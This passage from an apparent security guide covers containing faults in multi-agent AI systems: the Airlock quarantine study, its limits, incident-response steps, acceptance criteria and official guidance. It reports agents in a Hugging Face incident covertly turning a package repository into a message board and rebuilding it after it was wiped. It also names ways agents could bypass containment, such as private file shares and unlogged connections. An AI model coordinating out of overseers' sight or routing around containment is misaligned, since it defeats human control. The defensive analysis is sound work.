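When the alert came before the assistant read the schedule, simply blocking the faulty output worked best and kept all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. Each Airlock setting blocked the schedule in time in only one of five runs and averaged 9 correct answers. A company that can identify a bad file should therefore block it immediately, then trace who has read it.

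The optimized cut's advantage over full quarantine is also smaller than it appears from the medians. Across 48 matched workflow runs, it kept 4.3 percentage points more work on average, a difference that could be due to chance. It helped much more when tainted tasks continued to start new ones. In ten such runs, full quarantine kept 54 percent of the healthy work, while the optimized cut kept all of it.

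Those workflows used fixed programs instead of language models. Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 trials in which models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, prepared meeting rooms from a shared calendar and operated real lamps. Whenever a calendar entry was corrupted, the model that read it accepted the false booking. Neither Airlock setting allowed a wrong action after the alert. When the corrupted entry affected every meeting room, full quarantine left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while the optimized cut let the assistant answer five correctly.

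#### What Airlock assumes

Airlock needs an alert that identifies the fault. In the main comparisons, the researchers supplied an alert that named the true source. In 36 other runs, the alert reported only a symptom, and Airlock began its search at the symptom instead of the source. It still contained the fault in 27 of those runs, but failed in all nine runs of a workflow where the source had also fed other branches.

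Its built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its authority or ran past its time limit. They cannot detect a permitted payment to the wrong account, which has to be caught through drift monitoring or a supplier's complaint.

The guarantee also requires all messages, data and outside actions to pass through Airlock's software. An agent that can use a private file share or open its own network connection can spread a fault without the graph recording it.

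Finally, Zhan and colleagues assume that the fault does not adapt to evade containment. They include injected text as a possible cause but exclude agents that target the enforcement mechanism. An attacker who understood Airlock might try to taint a file that every agent reads, so that quarantine would bring the company to a halt.

Even under these assumptions, the evidence is limited. By the 3/n rule, 54 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.6 percent, and the true upper limit is higher because the runs repeat a smaller number of set-ups. With 63 agents, the central program fell behind in reading the records, and only 1 of 22 runs was clean. Airlock never falsely reported that it had contained the fault, but a company with hundreds of agents could not use this version.

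### Decide what to stop before an incident

Saul (2026), who manages the incident response team for Amazon Web Services' customers, advises companies to write a containment decision tree in advance, setting out what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing. For the finance agent, the mildest step might be to withdraw the payment tool, which would still let the agent read and sort invoices. The company could then pause the agent, then every agent that has read its recent output, and stop the orchestrator only if the fault is still spreading.

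The faster these steps happen, the more damage they can prevent. If the finance agent takes 200 actions in an eight-hour day, a response that takes half an hour allows about 12 more actions, so software should be able to withdraw the payment tool without waiting for a meeting. FINOS recommends circuit breakers, which automatically isolate a failing agent while the rest of the system continues with reduced capabilities.

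Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is risky because it can repeat actions the system has already taken. When Zhan and colleagues did this in LangGraph, a common agent framework, the rerun repeated 25 external actions. A finance system that did the same could pay suppliers twice.

Stopping the agents also leaves the channels they used in place. The agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had turned a package repository into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository, but newly started agents built another board within two days. The company running the agents needs to close the channel, clean the affected memories and have someone approve repaired files. In one of Zhan and colleagues' trials, agents that read a faulty document in order to correct it also became tainted.

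### Acceptance criteria

A reviewer should agree on pass marks before the tests begin. The following criteria would suit the invented company.

| Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity and temporary credentials | Expired and borrowed credentials fail |
| No call chosen by the tester goes beyond the map | Results for each agent, the orchestrator and the most dangerous pairs |
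| Attacks on the models stay below a set rate | Number of trials, the 95% bound and a separate adaptive test |
| Irreversible actions need approval of the exact action | Altered and reused approvals fail |
| Disclosure and drift tests pass | Results for the current model, prompt and memory |
| The company can stop any agent or tool within a set time | A timed drill |
| The log shows who read and did what | Someone reconstructs a test incident from the log alone |
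| Ordinary work still gets done | Completion rates with the controls on and off |

The software controls should have no failures, but the permitted rate of model failures can depend on how much harm a failure would cause. A reviewer might accept an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate, which takes about 300 trials without a failure, for an agent that drafts internal notes, and require many more such trials for one that moves money.

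#### How the criteria compare with official guidance

OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, released the 2026 edition of its top ten for agentic applications in December 2025, and it is still current. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes entries for hijacked goals, supply chains, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and people's misplaced trust in agents. The reviewer can check that at least one test covers each entry. The reviewer still needs the map, because the list does not identify which agents in a particular company can reach payroll.

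NIST's newest guidance, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), supports the criteria on identity and logging. Published in October, it sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have a distinct identity traceable to whoever launched it, minimal access that is temporary and revocable, and a log it cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't meet every principle, so a reviewer may have to accept substitutes for some of them.

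NIST has no finished set of controls for systems like the one in this example. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still lists multi-agent systems as a proposed use case. ("Super intelligence" is the term US agencies must now use for AI.) NIST's attack taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a November draft. It offers standard terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, which would help a reviewer compare test reports from different suppliers.

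The criterion on stopping agents is consistent with ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued on October 16. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents, but can also apply to companies that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that organizations should have ways to block or terminate agents quickly, and should design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that operators should confirm containment before agents resume work.

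The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. They count an attacker's injected text as an instruction, so a hijacked agent falls outside the definition unless it also departs from its mandate on its own. A company that copied this definition into its response plan could leave out the attack it is most likely to face. The plan should start from what the agent did, because responders may not know the cause for days. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guidance and write about autonomous agents, so more specific advice may follow.

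### When to make a new threat model

Acceptance applies to the system the reviewer tested. Four kinds of change call for a new threat model, though the company can reuse the parts the change doesn't affect.

| Change | What to reconsider | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, or new powers for an old one | Direct reach and the tool's supplier | Chosen calls from every agent, and pairs that include its holder |
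| New link between agents | Influenced reach | Messages, shared memory and a compromised orchestrator |
| New model | Resistance to attacks, disclosure and drift | Every test in which a model decides |
| New data source | Who can write to it and who can read it | Injection, disclosure and forbidden combinations of data |

One new permission can greatly increase an agent's influenced reach. If the HR agent gains permission to send free-text requests to finance, its influenced reach grows from 5 tools and 1,200 records to 12 tools and 10,200 records.

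People will forget to report some of these changes. The software that registers tools and issues credentials can help by refusing any tool, link, model or data source that is not in the approved map.
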